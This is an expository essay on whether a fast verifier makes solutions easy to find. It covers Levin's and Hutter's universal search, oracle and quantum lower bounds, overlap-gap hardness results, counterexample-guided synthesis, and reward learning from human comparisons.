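Suppose 111 is the only program that finds a solution, it needs 5 steps including the check, and the others never stop. Program 111 runs out of time in the round of 32 and succeeds in the round of 64, after 121 total steps across all programs and rounds. With perfect time-sharing, the bound would have been 2³ × 5 = 40 steps.

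Chedid gives 2^(l(p)+1) × t as the bound for the version with rounds, which would be 80 here. His derivation assumes that the last budget is exactly large enough, but it can be almost twice what p needs. The earlier rounds can then double the total again, so the safe bound is 2^(l(p)+2) × t, or 160. The extra factor of two hardly matters next to 2^l(p). The table below shows 2^l(p) and how long the search might take if the solver needs only a microsecond to find its answer and have it checked.

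| Length of the solver | Factor 2^l(p) | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | about 1 second |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 4 × 10^16 years |
| 1,000 bits | about 1.1 × 10^301 | about 3 × 10^287 years |

At eight bits per character, 20 bits is less than three characters of code, and 1,000 bits is 125 characters. Faster computers help very little, because a machine a thousand times as fast can find a solver only about ten bits longer in the same time.

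Running time and length trade off against each other. The search takes 2^50 steps to find either a 20-bit program that runs for 2^30 steps or a 40-bit program that runs for 2^10. In effect, it orders candidates by the length of the program that produces them plus the logarithm of that program's running time. Trakhtenbrot remarks that this restores the reputation of exhaustive search, which is optimal if it tries candidates in the right order.

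The order can still be a poor one for any particular input. A program that prints one prime factor of RSA-260 needs about 431 bits for the digits and slightly more for the print instruction. A serious factoring program might take 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. Levin's search would therefore find the factor by printing guesses, or by an equally crude method, long before it ran the first step of the factoring program. The factoring program would find a factor first only for numbers of nearly 50,000 digits or more, whose prime factors can take more than 80,000 bits to write down.

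### What the theorem guarantees

Levin's search is slower than any solver p, including ones nobody has discovered, by at most the factor 2^l(p), which does not depend on the input x. If P = NP, for example, some program finds solutions to satisfiability problems in polynomial time, and Levin's search then does so too on every formula that can be made true. The verifier is the only part of the search that is specific to satisfiability, so anyone can write the search down today without knowing that program or having a proof that P = NP.

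No search method can beat Levin's search by more than a constant factor, because Levin's search would run that method as one of its programs. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, uses this argument to defend a cruder scheme, which runs program number 1 on every second step, number 2 on every second step that remains, and so on. Program number 50 gets 2^−50 of the time, even though its code may be only a few bits long. A textbook had suggested that this made the scheme inferior in the long run, and Hutter replied that the scheme also runs Levin's search, at a fixed fraction of full speed. He still recommends Levin's search in practice, "because also constants matter".

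The guarantee covers only inputs that have a solution. If a formula cannot be made true, the search runs forever. If candidates have a maximum length, the computer can spend half its time checking every candidate in turn. This will eventually establish that there is no solution, but it may take 2^100 checks for a formula with 100 variables. Trakhtenbrot mentions an open question, which he credits to Juris Hartmanis, about whether any algorithm is optimal both for inputs with solutions and for inputs without them.

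The check also has to be fast, because it must run on every candidate that any program prints. Its verdict must be reliable too. When a task involves chance, a single trial may not show whether a program works. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin's search to such tasks.

The theorem does not guarantee that the constant is small enough for the search to be practical. *Algorithmic Information Theory* concludes that the constant makes universal search inapplicable in this form. It credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants, which rely on a carefully chosen programming language, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, and subroutines saved from earlier tasks. Hutter also reports that researchers have used Levin's search successfully on rather difficult machine learning problems.

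The idea of saving subroutines goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1985 that a solver should be able to refer to solutions it has already found. Chedid thinks this work deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose that a solver takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but consists of five routines from a library of 1,024. Each reference takes 10 bits, so the solver shrinks to about 50 bits, and the factor falls from 10^301 to about 10^15. That is still enormous, but every further bit saved halves it. Achille and Soatto prove a general version of this, in which the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from past data equals the amount of information that the data share with the solution. (Trained proposers can be seen as an attempt to collect this speed-up.)

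### Searching through proofs instead

Some exact problems have no verifier that is much faster than solving them. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, or matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps and a cleverer one takes a multiple of n^2.81, but the only way he knows to confirm a product is to work it out again. Levin's search would have to do this for every candidate. (A randomised test can confirm a product in about n² steps, with a small chance of false acceptance.)

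Hutter's algorithm does without a verifier for answers. It starts from an exact specification of a function, such as a slow program that computes it, and looks for faster programs together with proofs about them. Three processes run side by side:

- One uses 10% of the computer's time to go through all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p computes the specified function on every input, and that it never takes more than t_p(x) steps.
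- Another uses 10% to work out the time limits t_p(x) for the input in hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- The last uses 80% to run the best program found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it finishes.

For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (the time needed to compute t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the last process. Because its limits double, it may use up to four times as many steps as p needs, and it has only 80% of the computer, so the total is 4/0.8 = 5 times. The middle term is usually small for long inputs, since evaluating a formula such as 2n³ takes far less time than carrying out 2n³ steps.

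This looks much better than Levin's bound, because the huge multiplier on the solver's running time has gone. If somebody proved tomorrow that a program multiplies matrices in n² × log(n) steps, Hutter's algorithm would already have been within a factor of 5 of it for large enough n. But the bound also includes an additive constant, c_p, which covers the search for the proof. It is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² for a proof of L bits, leaving out a further constant. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is shorter than almost any real one, the search would take about 10^309 steps before the factor of 5 meant anything. The algorithm could at least save its place in the list of proofs, so that it would not have to repeat the whole search for later inputs. *The New AI* calls additive constants preferable to multiplicative ones but says that either kind may make these methods infeasible in practice.

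Levin's search accepts a correct answer for this x even from a program that is wrong on every other input, and nothing has to be proved about the program. Hutter's method instead requires a proof that covers all inputs, so it excludes any program that always works but can't be proved to. This restriction is necessary because, by a theorem of Manuel Blum's, some problems have no fastest program, since for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter's method avoids this difficulty by considering only programs with proofs.

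Yet Hutter's algorithm also depends on a verifier, which checks proofs instead of answers. The goal must be stated formally before there is anything to prove, and Hutter writes that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all". A buyer who can recognise a good refrigerator but cannot define one could in principle act as the verifier in Levin's search by judging each candidate, but could not supply the formal definition that Hutter's algorithm needs.

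### Does the verifier contribute only a stopping rule?

Someone who claims that a verifier contains a specification for solving can appeal to Levin's theorem. Levin's search program is the same for every problem except for a slot where the verifier V goes. Once V is filled in, the program is complete and finds a solution whenever one exists. Achille and Soatto similarly conclude that learning from past problems can only save time, because a solver with a reliable checker could prove a theorem by going through all possible proofs, without ever having studied mathematics.

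An obvious reply is that the verifier contributes only the stopping rule, and that all the solving happens in the enumeration. Levin's search runs the same programs in the same order whether it is looking for a divisor or a proof, and V only determines when it stops. In Achille and Soatto's formal definition the checker is an oracle, meaning that the search receives its verdicts but no information about how it reaches them.

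The reply describes the procedure correctly but understates the importance of the stopping rule. Replacing the verifier while keeping the same search changes the output from a divisor to a proof. If only the search order changes, the output is still a solution, though perhaps a different one if V accepts several, and finding it may take a second or longer than the age of the universe. For the lock, all 33.2 bits of selection come from stopping at the right one of 10^10 settings, since a machine that tried every setting without detecting when the lock opened would not identify the right one.

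The reply also leaves out what the programs can read. In a satisfiability problem, x is the formula itself, which is the exact condition a solution must meet. Achille and Soatto also allow the search to receive a description of the verifier along with x, so that it "is not blind". Some of the programs will then analyse that description and work backwards from it, and the bound guarantees that Levin's search does as well as the best of them, up to the constant. The burglar with yes/no access has nothing to read, so every program can only print a guess at the setting, and the verifier serves only as a stopping rule.

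The forum commenter is therefore right in principle that only engineering separates recognising good answers from finding them, as long as a good answer exists and the judge is reliable. A competent student could program Levin's search in an afternoon, but it may need 2^l(p) times as much computing as the solver p. The engineering task is to remove that factor, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can do so for a particular problem.

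## Why a fast verifier can leave solutions out of reach

Levin's search can take 2^l(p) times as long as the best solver p, where l(p) is the length of p in bits. How much of that factor can be removed depends on the searcher's access to the verifier. If the searcher can only test candidates, there is a proven limit on how fast it can find a solution. That limit no longer applies if the searcher can read the verifier's code, but for some verifiers whose code is public, nobody has found a feasible search.

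### Yes/no access

Suppose the owner of the ten-dial lock chose its setting at random, so that all 10^10 settings are equally likely. Until the lock opens, the burglar receives nothing but refusals. Even a plan that takes every earlier result into account therefore amounts to a list of settings to try in order. The right setting is equally likely to be in any position on the list, so if the list has no repeats, the average number of tries is

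(1 + 2 + 3 + … + 10^10) / 10^10 = (10^10 + 1) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10^9.

Repeating guesses only raises the average number of tries. Choosing the list at random does not help either, because every list without repeats has the same average. The burglar learns only about 1.4 × 10^−10 bits from the first refusal, out of the 33.2 bits needed. An owner who used a date of birth would be easier to rob, but only because the burglar knows something about people's habits, which the lock's refusals do not reveal.

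A quantum computer can do better if the lock is a computation that it can run. It represents all the settings at once and gives each an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of reading out that setting at the end. In Lov Grover's search algorithm, every amplitude starts at 1/100,000, so each setting has a probability of 1 in 10^10. Each round then has two steps:

1. One query to the verifier reverses the sign of the right setting's amplitude, which becomes −1/100,000.
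2. The computer reflects every amplitude about the average. The average is still almost exactly 1/100,000, so the right setting's amplitude rises to about 3/100,000, while the others hardly change.

The next round raises the amplitude to about 5/100,000. After k rounds it is very close to sin((2k + 1)/100,000), which reaches its maximum of 1 when k is about (π/4) × 100,000. The computer therefore needs about 79,000 queries instead of five billion. It must stop there, because further rounds reduce the amplitude.

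Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) prove in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that no quantum algorithm can improve on this square root by more than a constant factor. Their theorem concerns a random oracle, a black box that the computer can query but not inspect. If candidates have n bits, some NP problems posed in terms of the box take a quantum computer on the order of 2^(n/2) steps.

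This is roughly because a query spread over many settings barely tests any of them. When an algorithm makes T queries to a lock that never opens, each query spreads a total probability of 1 over the 10^10 settings, so some setting receives at most T/10^10 from all the queries together. Making that setting the right one would change the computer's final state by at most 2T/√(10^10), or T/50,000. With 5,000 queries the change is at most 0.1, too small to reliably distinguish a lock that opens at that setting from one that never opens.

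Grover's algorithm effectively halves the bits of selection, from 33.2 to 16.6. Doubling the number of dials cancels the gain, since a 20-dial lock would again require billions of queries.

### Reading the verifier's code

Both limits assume that the searcher cannot look inside the lock. Suppose the lock is a short program that multiplies the setting by 7 and opens if the last ten digits of the result are 0000000003. A burglar with only yes/no access still needs five billion tries on average, but one who can read the program can work backwards. Multiplying by 7,142,857,143 undoes multiplication by 7 when only the last ten digits count, so the setting is the last ten digits of 3 × 7,142,857,143, which are 1428571429.

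P versus NP is the question of whether a searcher can always exploit the code in some such way. If P ≠ NP, some fast verifiers have no fast solver, even for a searcher who understands every line of the code. The theorem about random oracles does not settle this question, because a random oracle has no short code to read.

It does lend some support to a common view of NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. According to *Theory of quantum computation*, many people believe that solving these problems is essentially a search without structure. If so, a quantum computer could not solve them in polynomial time. Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for factoring, but *Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure* (2022) points out that such problems have a lot of algebraic structure and that few researchers expect them to be NP-complete.

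### Reversing a hash function

Cryptographers design hash functions to have as little usable structure as possible. A common one, SHA-256, turns a text of almost any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The output for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the output for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Reversing the function means finding a text y that produces a given output x.

The verifier for this task computes the hash of y and compares it with x. It is short and public, and an ordinary laptop can run it millions of times a second. Yet no published method of reversing the full function is much better than trying texts until one works. That would take about 2^256 (10^77) attempts, or more than 10^57 years at a trillion attempts a second. Grover's quantum search algorithm would still need about 3 × 10^38 queries.

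The hash function puts the search out of reach only when the text is also hard to guess. If the ten-dial lock stored only the SHA-256 hash of its setting, a laptop computing ten million hashes a second could try every setting in 17 minutes.

No one has proved that SHA-256 is hard to reverse. Checking a proposed text is easy, so a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse some family of fast hash functions with ever longer outputs would also prove P ≠ NP. The nearest result in Bennett and colleagues is a proof that a quantum computer needs at least about 2^(n/3) steps for certain problems based on random black-box permutations, which are functions that produce each output exactly once. This bound doesn't cover real hash functions, because an attacker can study their code.

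### Hard cases and typical cases

A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that hash functions are safe. It would mean that every fast algorithm for satisfiability fails on some formulas, but those formulas could be extremely rare. A hash function has to be hard to reverse for nearly every text that people are likely to use.

Factoring a number can be easy or hard, depending on how the number was chosen. Half of all whole numbers are even, and about 92% have a prime factor below 1,000. A laptop would therefore usually find a proper divisor of a random 260-digit number at once. The makers of RSA-260 avoided the easy cases by multiplying two large primes.

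Other problems seem to remain hard on random inputs, though less hard than in the worst case. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, describes a club in which any two members know each other with probability one half, and asks for the largest group whose members all know one another. A group is easy to check, since 30 people form only 435 pairs. Thirty random members pass with probability 2^−435, which amounts to 435 bits of selection for blind guessing. Yet a club of a million members contains about 4 × 10^16 such groups of 30 on average.

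A simple way to build a group is to pick any member, keep only that person's acquaintances, pick one of those, and continue. Each pick halves the number of candidates left, so a club of a million runs out after about 20 picks. For N members, this gives a group of about log2(N) people. When N is very large, the largest group has about 2 × log2(N). Richard Karp observed in 1976 that a very simple algorithm reaches half the optimum, and he challenged others to do better. No one has found a polynomial-time method that beats it by any fixed percentage, which Gamarnik calls embarrassing.

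P ≠ NP implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of N^0.99 of the largest group in every possible club. Random clubs are much easier, because a factor of 2 is simple to achieve. P ≠ NP doesn't explain the difficulty of doing better in them, since nobody has shown that finding larger groups in random clubs would help with the worst ones.

For a few problems, researchers have shown that an algorithm that nearly always works on random instances is enough to solve the worst ones. One such problem is computing the permanent of an n × n matrix M, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime. If R is a random matrix, the permanent of M + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. For t = 1, 2, …, n + 1, each matrix M + tR is itself completely random, so the algorithm can compute these n + 1 permanents. They determine the polynomial, and its value at t = 0 is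 the permanent of M.

*Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) reports a similar link for the symmetric binary perceptron, a problem in which the solver must choose weights of +1 or −1 so that many random weighted sums all stay close to zero. According to a recent result, random cases of this problem are hard if, as is assumed, finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard in the worst case.

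### Landscapes that mislead step-by-step search

Without such a link, researchers can study how the solutions are arranged and whether a particular kind of search could reach them. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, grants that any solvable problem with a test is "trivial" in one sense, because exhaustive search will eventually solve it. But he estimates that following every path through a game of chess would involve about 10^120 choices of move, so a practical solver has to use what it learns during the search.

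A solver can search by hill-climbing, making small changes to a candidate and keeping those that raise its score. Minsky notes that being able to tell which of two candidates is better does not, by itself, improve on exhaustive search. The solver also needs some notion of which untried candidates resemble the successful ones, and similar candidates have to score similarly.

An obvious score for a proposed divisor of 1,001 is its remainder, with smaller remainders counting as better. Starting from 48, a hill-climber that moves one number at a time finds the following:

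| Proposed divisor | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 48 | 41 |
| 49 | 21 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 51 | 32 |

The search stops at 50, which looks almost perfect but is far from any divisor, the closest being 77. Minsky thinks the main trouble with really difficult problems is usually that the search may never find a significant peak, rather than that it stops at a false one like this. In such problems, most small changes have no effect on the score and the rest have a large one. He calls this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. On the ten-dial lock, turning one dial makes no difference unless the other nine are already right. A solver that takes small steps will therefore wander without guidance from the score, and taking steps large enough to leave the flat region would mean giving up hill climbing.

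He adds that hill-climbing may become feasible again if the solver uses a different notion of similarity. The mesa phenomenon therefore obstructs one way of moving among candidates, but does not show that the problem is hard for every method.

### The overlap gap property

Mathematicians have used a more precise obstacle, the overlap gap property, to prove that whole classes of algorithms fail. Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, explains it with independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no links between them. Suppose n people might come to a party and each pair has quarrelled with probability d/n, so everyone has quarrelled with about d others. An independent set is a guest list on which no two people have quarrelled. When n and d are large, the longest such list has about 2n × log(d)/d names, using natural logarithms.

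An algorithm can go through the people in any order and invite each person who has not quarrelled with anyone already invited. This produces a list about half as long, and no known polynomial-time algorithm does substantially better.

Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan showed that any two lists longer than about 85% of the maximum length have either many names in common or few. If, for illustration, they always shared more than 60% of their names or less than 40%, the overlap gap would be the range from 40% to 60%, where no pair falls.

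The gap is an obstacle for stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input does. The proof starts with one random set of quarrels and redraws the pairs one at a time until all are new, running the algorithm after every change. If the algorithm produced a long list every time, the overlap with the first list would fall from 100% to below 40%, because the final quarrels are independent of the original ones and long lists for the two have few names in common. A stable algorithm replaces only a few names at a time, so some list along the way would share about 50% of its names with the first. But the gap also applies to long lists from different stages, so no two of them can share about half their names, and the algorithm must fail to produce a long list at some stage.

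Local algorithms are stable in this way because they decide whether to invite someone by looking only at quarrels within a fixed number of links of that person, so one new quarrel affects only a few decisions. According to *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (2025), the result refuted a conjecture of Hatami, Lovász and Szegedy about what local algorithms can achieve. Other stable methods include some quantum algorithms and computing the list with low-degree polynomials, which combine only a limited number of input values in each product.

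The first proof left lists between 50% and 85% of the maximum length unexplained. Rahman and Virág closed this range by comparing many lists at once instead of two, according to *Algorithmic Phase Transition for Large Independent Sets in Dense Hypergraphs* (2026). The barrier for local algorithms now begins at half the maximum, where the known fast algorithms stop. Known fast algorithms also fall short in random satisfiability problems. With 20 variables in each clause, solutions almost always exist up to roughly 727,000 clauses per variable, but these algorithms find them only up to about 157,000. Gamarnik reports that when clauses are long, the limit for stable algorithms also matches the point where the known fast algorithms stop.

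A problem whose solutions are far apart is not necessarily hard. In the symmetric binary perceptron, nearly every solution is isolated from all the others, yet algorithms still find solutions when there are few enough sums to control. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) explains that a search can follow unusual routes to rare regions instead of finding a typical solution. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves, without using an overlap gap, that stable algorithms still cannot reliably find the isolated solutions.

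### Easy problems with the same gap

Some easy problems also have the gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that the independent set problem is hard.

In the random k-XORSAT problem, each variable is 0 or 1, and each random linear equation fixes whether the sum of a few variables is even or odd. Yung (2024), in *Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem*, studies cases with enough equations that the solutions split into exponentially many separate clusters. In these cases, he proves that several algorithms that set one variable at a time by looking at nearby equations almost always fail. Yet Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations together to remove variables, solves the system in polynomial time.

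Gaussian elimination can succeed because it is not stable. Suppose the equations set x1 to 0 and each later variable equal to the one before it. If the first equation is changed to set x1 to 1, every variable in the solution changes from 0 to 1.

Researchers mostly treated linear equations as a special case because of their algebraic structure. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, found the same gap in the problem of finding the shortest path between two points in a random network. Two paths close to the shortest length almost always share either hardly any links or all of them, because two that shared half would form a short loop near one end, and random networks have few short loops. A standard algorithm still finds the shortest path easily by listing the points one link away from the start, then two links away, and so on. Like Gaussian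 elimination, this algorithm is unstable, because one new link may create a shorter path along an entirely different route.

Li and Schramm also criticise the proofs themselves. The argument about guest lists shows only that an algorithm fails somewhere along a long sequence of inputs. With 1,000 people there are 499,500 pairs to redraw, so an algorithm that failed on one input in 100,000 would be expected to fail about five times in the sequence. That algorithm would be reliable enough for most users, and the proof does not rule it out. Li and Schramm show that this weakness matters in practice, because polynomials of fairly low degree find near-shortest paths with high probability despite the gap.

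Two months later, Huang and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, answered part of this criticism. They prove that for large independent sets and several other problems, the share of inputs on which low-degree polynomials succeed shrinks to zero as the problem grows. Their proof depends on the probability p that a random input lacks the gap. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that algorithms may need a running time of at least some fixed power of 1/p. For independent sets in sparse networks, p shrinks exponentially with the size of the problem, which suggests an exponential running time. For shortest paths, the known bound on p shrinks so slowly that the rule predicts no serious difficulty.

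This is a reasonable explanation of why the two problems differ, but linear equations are still an exception to the rule, as Huang and Sellke acknowledge. The rule also assumes that low-degree polynomials can stand in for fast algorithms in general, which is known to be false in some cases. Li and Schramm question whether stable algorithms are suited to problems whose best solutions change completely after a small change in the input. They suggest trying to rule out unstable methods, such as linear programming, instead.

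The theorems remain valid, and they do not depend on P ≠ NP. They show that local algorithms and low-degree polynomials will not find larger independent sets in random networks. An unstable method might, perhaps by exploiting structure that nobody has noticed. Gamarnik thinks the barrier quite possibly applies to every polynomial-time algorithm, but says that a proof is out of reach for now. Since an independent set is easy to check, such a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP.

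## How feedback richer than yes or no shortens the search

The ten-dial lock becomes easy to open if it clicks whenever a dial reaches its right digit. The burglar turns the first dial until it clicks, leaves it there and moves on to the second. Each dial takes at most nine tests, because if nine digits are silent the tenth must be right. All ten dials take at most 90 tests, and 54 on average. At one test a second, the average search takes less than a minute instead of some 160 years.

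Some real locks have nearly this flaw. Wikipedia's *Combination lock* describes a cheap kind in which a toothed pin runs through a row of notched discs. If careless machining has left the discs imprecise, pulling on the pin presses one tooth harder than the others against its disc. The burglar turns that disc until a slight click shows that the tooth has dropped into the notch, then does the same with the other discs.

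The right setting is as rare as before, so the bits of selection are still 33.2. The clicks help because they let the burglar judge each dial separately, so that the numbers of possibilities add up instead of multiplying. The saving shrinks quickly if the lock clicks only when a whole group of neighbouring dials is right:

| Dials in each group | Number of groups | Tests needed at most |
|---|---|---|
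| 1 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 5 | 495 |
| 5 | 2 | 199,998 |
| 10 | 1 | 9,999,999,999 |

The last row is the original lock. Feedback in words can make just as large a difference. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning from detailed comments is in some cases exponentially faster than learning from a numerical reward.

### Whether a partial solution can be completed

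A digit on the lock is right or wrong whatever the other dials show. In most problems, whether one part of a candidate is right depends on the rest. The next best thing is to know whether a partial candidate can still be completed. Take this formula, in which a, b and c are each true or false:

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c) and (not a or not c)

Suppose a decider can tell whether any formula has a solution, but never produces one. It confirms that this formula has a solution, and the search then goes as follows:

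1. Set a to true and ask whether the rest can be completed. The answer is no, because b would have to be true, which requires c to be true, while the last bracket requires c to be false. So a must be false.
2. Keep a false, set b to true and ask again. The answer is yes.
3. Keep both, set c to true and ask again. The answer is yes, and the solution is complete.

The first "no" eliminated four of the eight possible assignments. With 100 variables, the method needs at most 101 questions, whereas a search with an ordinary verifier might have to try 2^100 assignments.

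The decider supplies the extra information, and it is much more powerful than the verifier. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the formula, but deciding whether a partial assignment can be completed is itself a satisfiability problem, and nobody has a fast algorithm for satisfiability. The procedure shows that finding a solution is not much harder than deciding whether one exists, but both may be infeasible.

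The same kind of help matters for language models, which write a text piece by piece. *Process verifiers* check whether an unfinished text can still be completed so that it meets a given constraint. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that generating such a text without a process verifier can be intractable, even if the constraint is only that a string of 0s and 1s must contain an even number of 1s. In one proof, the generator contains a secret string, and a query reveals nothing about that string unless the two match exactly, as with the silent lock. In another, nothing is hidden and a finished text is easy to check, but producing an acceptable one is at least as hard as satisfiability.

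The method works for formulas because a formula with one variable filled in is still a formula, so the decider can test it. The fast test for composite numbers cannot be used this way to find a divisor, because "does x have a divisor that begins with 7?" is not a question about whether some number is composite.

Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, asked whether a decider always helps find evidence if one may choose what counts as evidence. In their sense, search reduces to decision if at least one choice of verifier lets a solver with a decider find evidence in polynomial time. For composite numbers, the usual verifier checks a divisor, but one could replace it with a verifier that ignores the candidate and runs the fast test for compositeness itself, which would make finding acceptable evidence trivial.

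They prove that some problem in NP has no such verifier, provided that EE ≠ NEE. This assumption is a counterpart of P ≠ NP for running times of up to 2^(c × 2^n) steps, where n is the input length and c is a fixed number. It implies P ≠ NP, but when they wrote, it was an open question whether P ≠ NP would be enough for their theorem. The problem they construct cannot be one of the hardest in NP, because a decider for any of those can be used to find solutions in polynomial time, whichever verifier one chooses.

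Bellare and Goldwasser describe an earlier result of Leslie Valiant's that shows how a decider can be useless for a particular verifier. Under a different unproved assumption, he built a search problem in which every input has a solution, but no fast algorithm can find one for every input. A decider for this problem would always answer yes.

Bellare and Goldwasser could not name a natural problem of this kind, but they suggested a candidate: finding square roots modulo a large number N. For example, 10 squared is 100, which leaves remainder 23 when divided by 77, so 23 is a square modulo 77 and its root 10 is the evidence. Anyone who could always find such roots could also factor N. Nobody knew whether the ability to recognise squares would be enough to find their roots.

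### Counterexamples

A verifier that rejects a program can often report an input on which the program fails. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) uses these reports to write programs automatically. A learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far, a verifier looks for an input on which the program violates the specification, and the learner adds that input to its examples and tries again.

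Suppose the specification is "for all whole numbers x and y, return the larger". The learner has a sketch, or partial program, with four gaps: "if _ < _, return _, otherwise return _". Each gap takes x or y, which makes 16 candidates. If the learner goes through them in alphabetical order, skipping any that fail on a known example, the search runs like this:

| Proposed program | Counterexample | Candidates left |
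|---|---|---|
| if x < x, return x, otherwise return x | x = 0, y = 1 (returns 0) | 8 |
| if x < x, return x, otherwise return y | x = 1, y = 0 (returns 0) | 2 |
| if x < y, return y, otherwise return x | none | finished |

The condition x < x is never true, so the first program always returns x and the second always returns y. Each counterexample rules out the proposed program and every other program that fails on the same input. With only yes/no verdicts, the learner would have ruled out one program at a time and reached the correct one on the seventh proposal.

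The verifier that supplies the counterexamples is usually a general-purpose solver for logical formulas, though it can be a person. Jha and Seshia (2015) point out in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that a counterexample may not come with the right answer, so the learner may have to ask for it separately. They also describe a variant for when checking a whole program takes too much computation. The solver finds an input on which two surviving programs give different outputs, and an oracle then labels examples as right or wrong. For instance, after the first counterexample above, the input x = 1, y = 0 separates the programs that return y from those that return the larger number.

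Small counterexamples make an error easier to locate than large ones do, but Jha and Seshia prove that they don't extend what a learner can eventually learn. In their setting, there are infinitely many possible programs, examples of correct behaviour keep arriving, and the learner succeeds if it settles on a correct program after finitely many steps. A learner that receives the counterexample 50 can find the smallest one itself by checking 0, 1, 2 and so on until the specification rejects a number, though this takes extra checks.

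A limit on the size of counterexamples does matter. Suppose the correct program accepts either every whole number or every number up to some limit, and the verifier reports only counterexamples below 1,000. If the true limit is 5,000, a learner that guesses "every number" will never hear an objection. It will see accepted numbers up to 5,000, but it can't know that no larger one will follow. With unrestricted counterexamples, it would soon learn that there is a limit. (The families of programs in Jha and Seshia's own proofs make this point less well, because a learner could identify those programs from the accepted numbers alone.)

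They also consider a verifier that reports only counterexamples smaller than the largest accepted number seen so far. This resembles the industrial practice of simulating a system for about as long as its known correct runs. The verifier fails in the example above because every counterexample is larger than every accepted number. But it lets a learner with limited memory learn some programs that it could not learn from unrestricted counterexamples. The verifier's replies depend on which numbers have already appeared, so the learner can use them to recover examples it has forgotten. A learner with unlimited memory doesn't need this help, so the restriction only limits what it can learn.

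These theorems concern whether the learner ever succeeds, not how long it takes. For a finite set of programs, Jha and Seshia relate the number of counterexamples to the teaching dimension, the number of examples a teacher who knows the answer needs to single out any program in the set. In the example, the teaching dimension is two, the same number that the search above used. No single pair of numbers is enough, because "always return y" also gives the right answer if x is smaller than y, and so does "always return x" if x is larger.

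Needing few counterexamples does not guarantee a fast search, because the learner must still find a program that fits them. Finding one was trivial with 16 candidates, but Jha and Seshia prove that synthesis over finite domains is NP-hard for a large class of these methods. For some verifiers, a counterexample also adds nothing to a plain "no". If a burglar tries a wrong setting on the silent lock, the only evidence against it is that the lock stays shut.

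### Scores and comparisons

A lock might instead display how many dials are right, without showing which. Hill climbing was useless without this display, but it works here because each newly correct digit raises the number by one.

The burglar can find the combination even if the lock doesn't give the number of correct dials and only indicates which of two settings has more, or that they are equal. For the first dial, the burglar compares 0 with 1, then 2 with 3, and so on, leaving the other dials alone. One of the five comparisons must be unequal, which reveals the digit, so 50 comparisons are enough for all ten dials.

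A score helps only if it rises along a route to a solution. The remainder was a misleading score in the search for divisors of 1,001. In problems with the overlap gap property, stable algorithms fall short of the best solutions even though they can score every candidate exactly. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down a good score.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind obtained one from a person's comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. Normally a programmer writes the rule for the reward. Here the computer learnt the rule while three processes ran side by side:

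1. A simulated robot acts, and the learning algorithm changes its behaviour to increase the predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared.
3. A neural network that predicts the reward adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices so far.

If the network predicts total rewards of R1 and R2 for the two clips, it gives the person this probability of preferring the first:

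P = e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2).

If the rewards predicted for two clips are R1 = 2 and R2 = 1, the probability P that the person prefers the first clip is about 73%. If the person keeps choosing the second, training lowers the reward predicted for movements like those in the first. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, which lowers the 73% to 71%. They trained several networks to predict reward and asked the person about the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed most, though this made the results worse on some tasks.

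The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The robot learned it from about 900 comparisons between pairs of clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The 1,800 clips would last at most an hour in total, so the person saw no more than about 1.4% of what the robot did. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward rule by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip.

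The person supplied the extra information without being able to do a backflip or control the robot. But the judgements did more than recognise success. The robot began with random movements, so a judge who could answer only "is this a backflip?" would presumably have said no for a long time, and the learning algorithm would have had nothing to work with. Asking which of two failures was closer gave it a direction from the start. (Alignment researchers later cited the backflip in arguing over whether a good judge is enough.)

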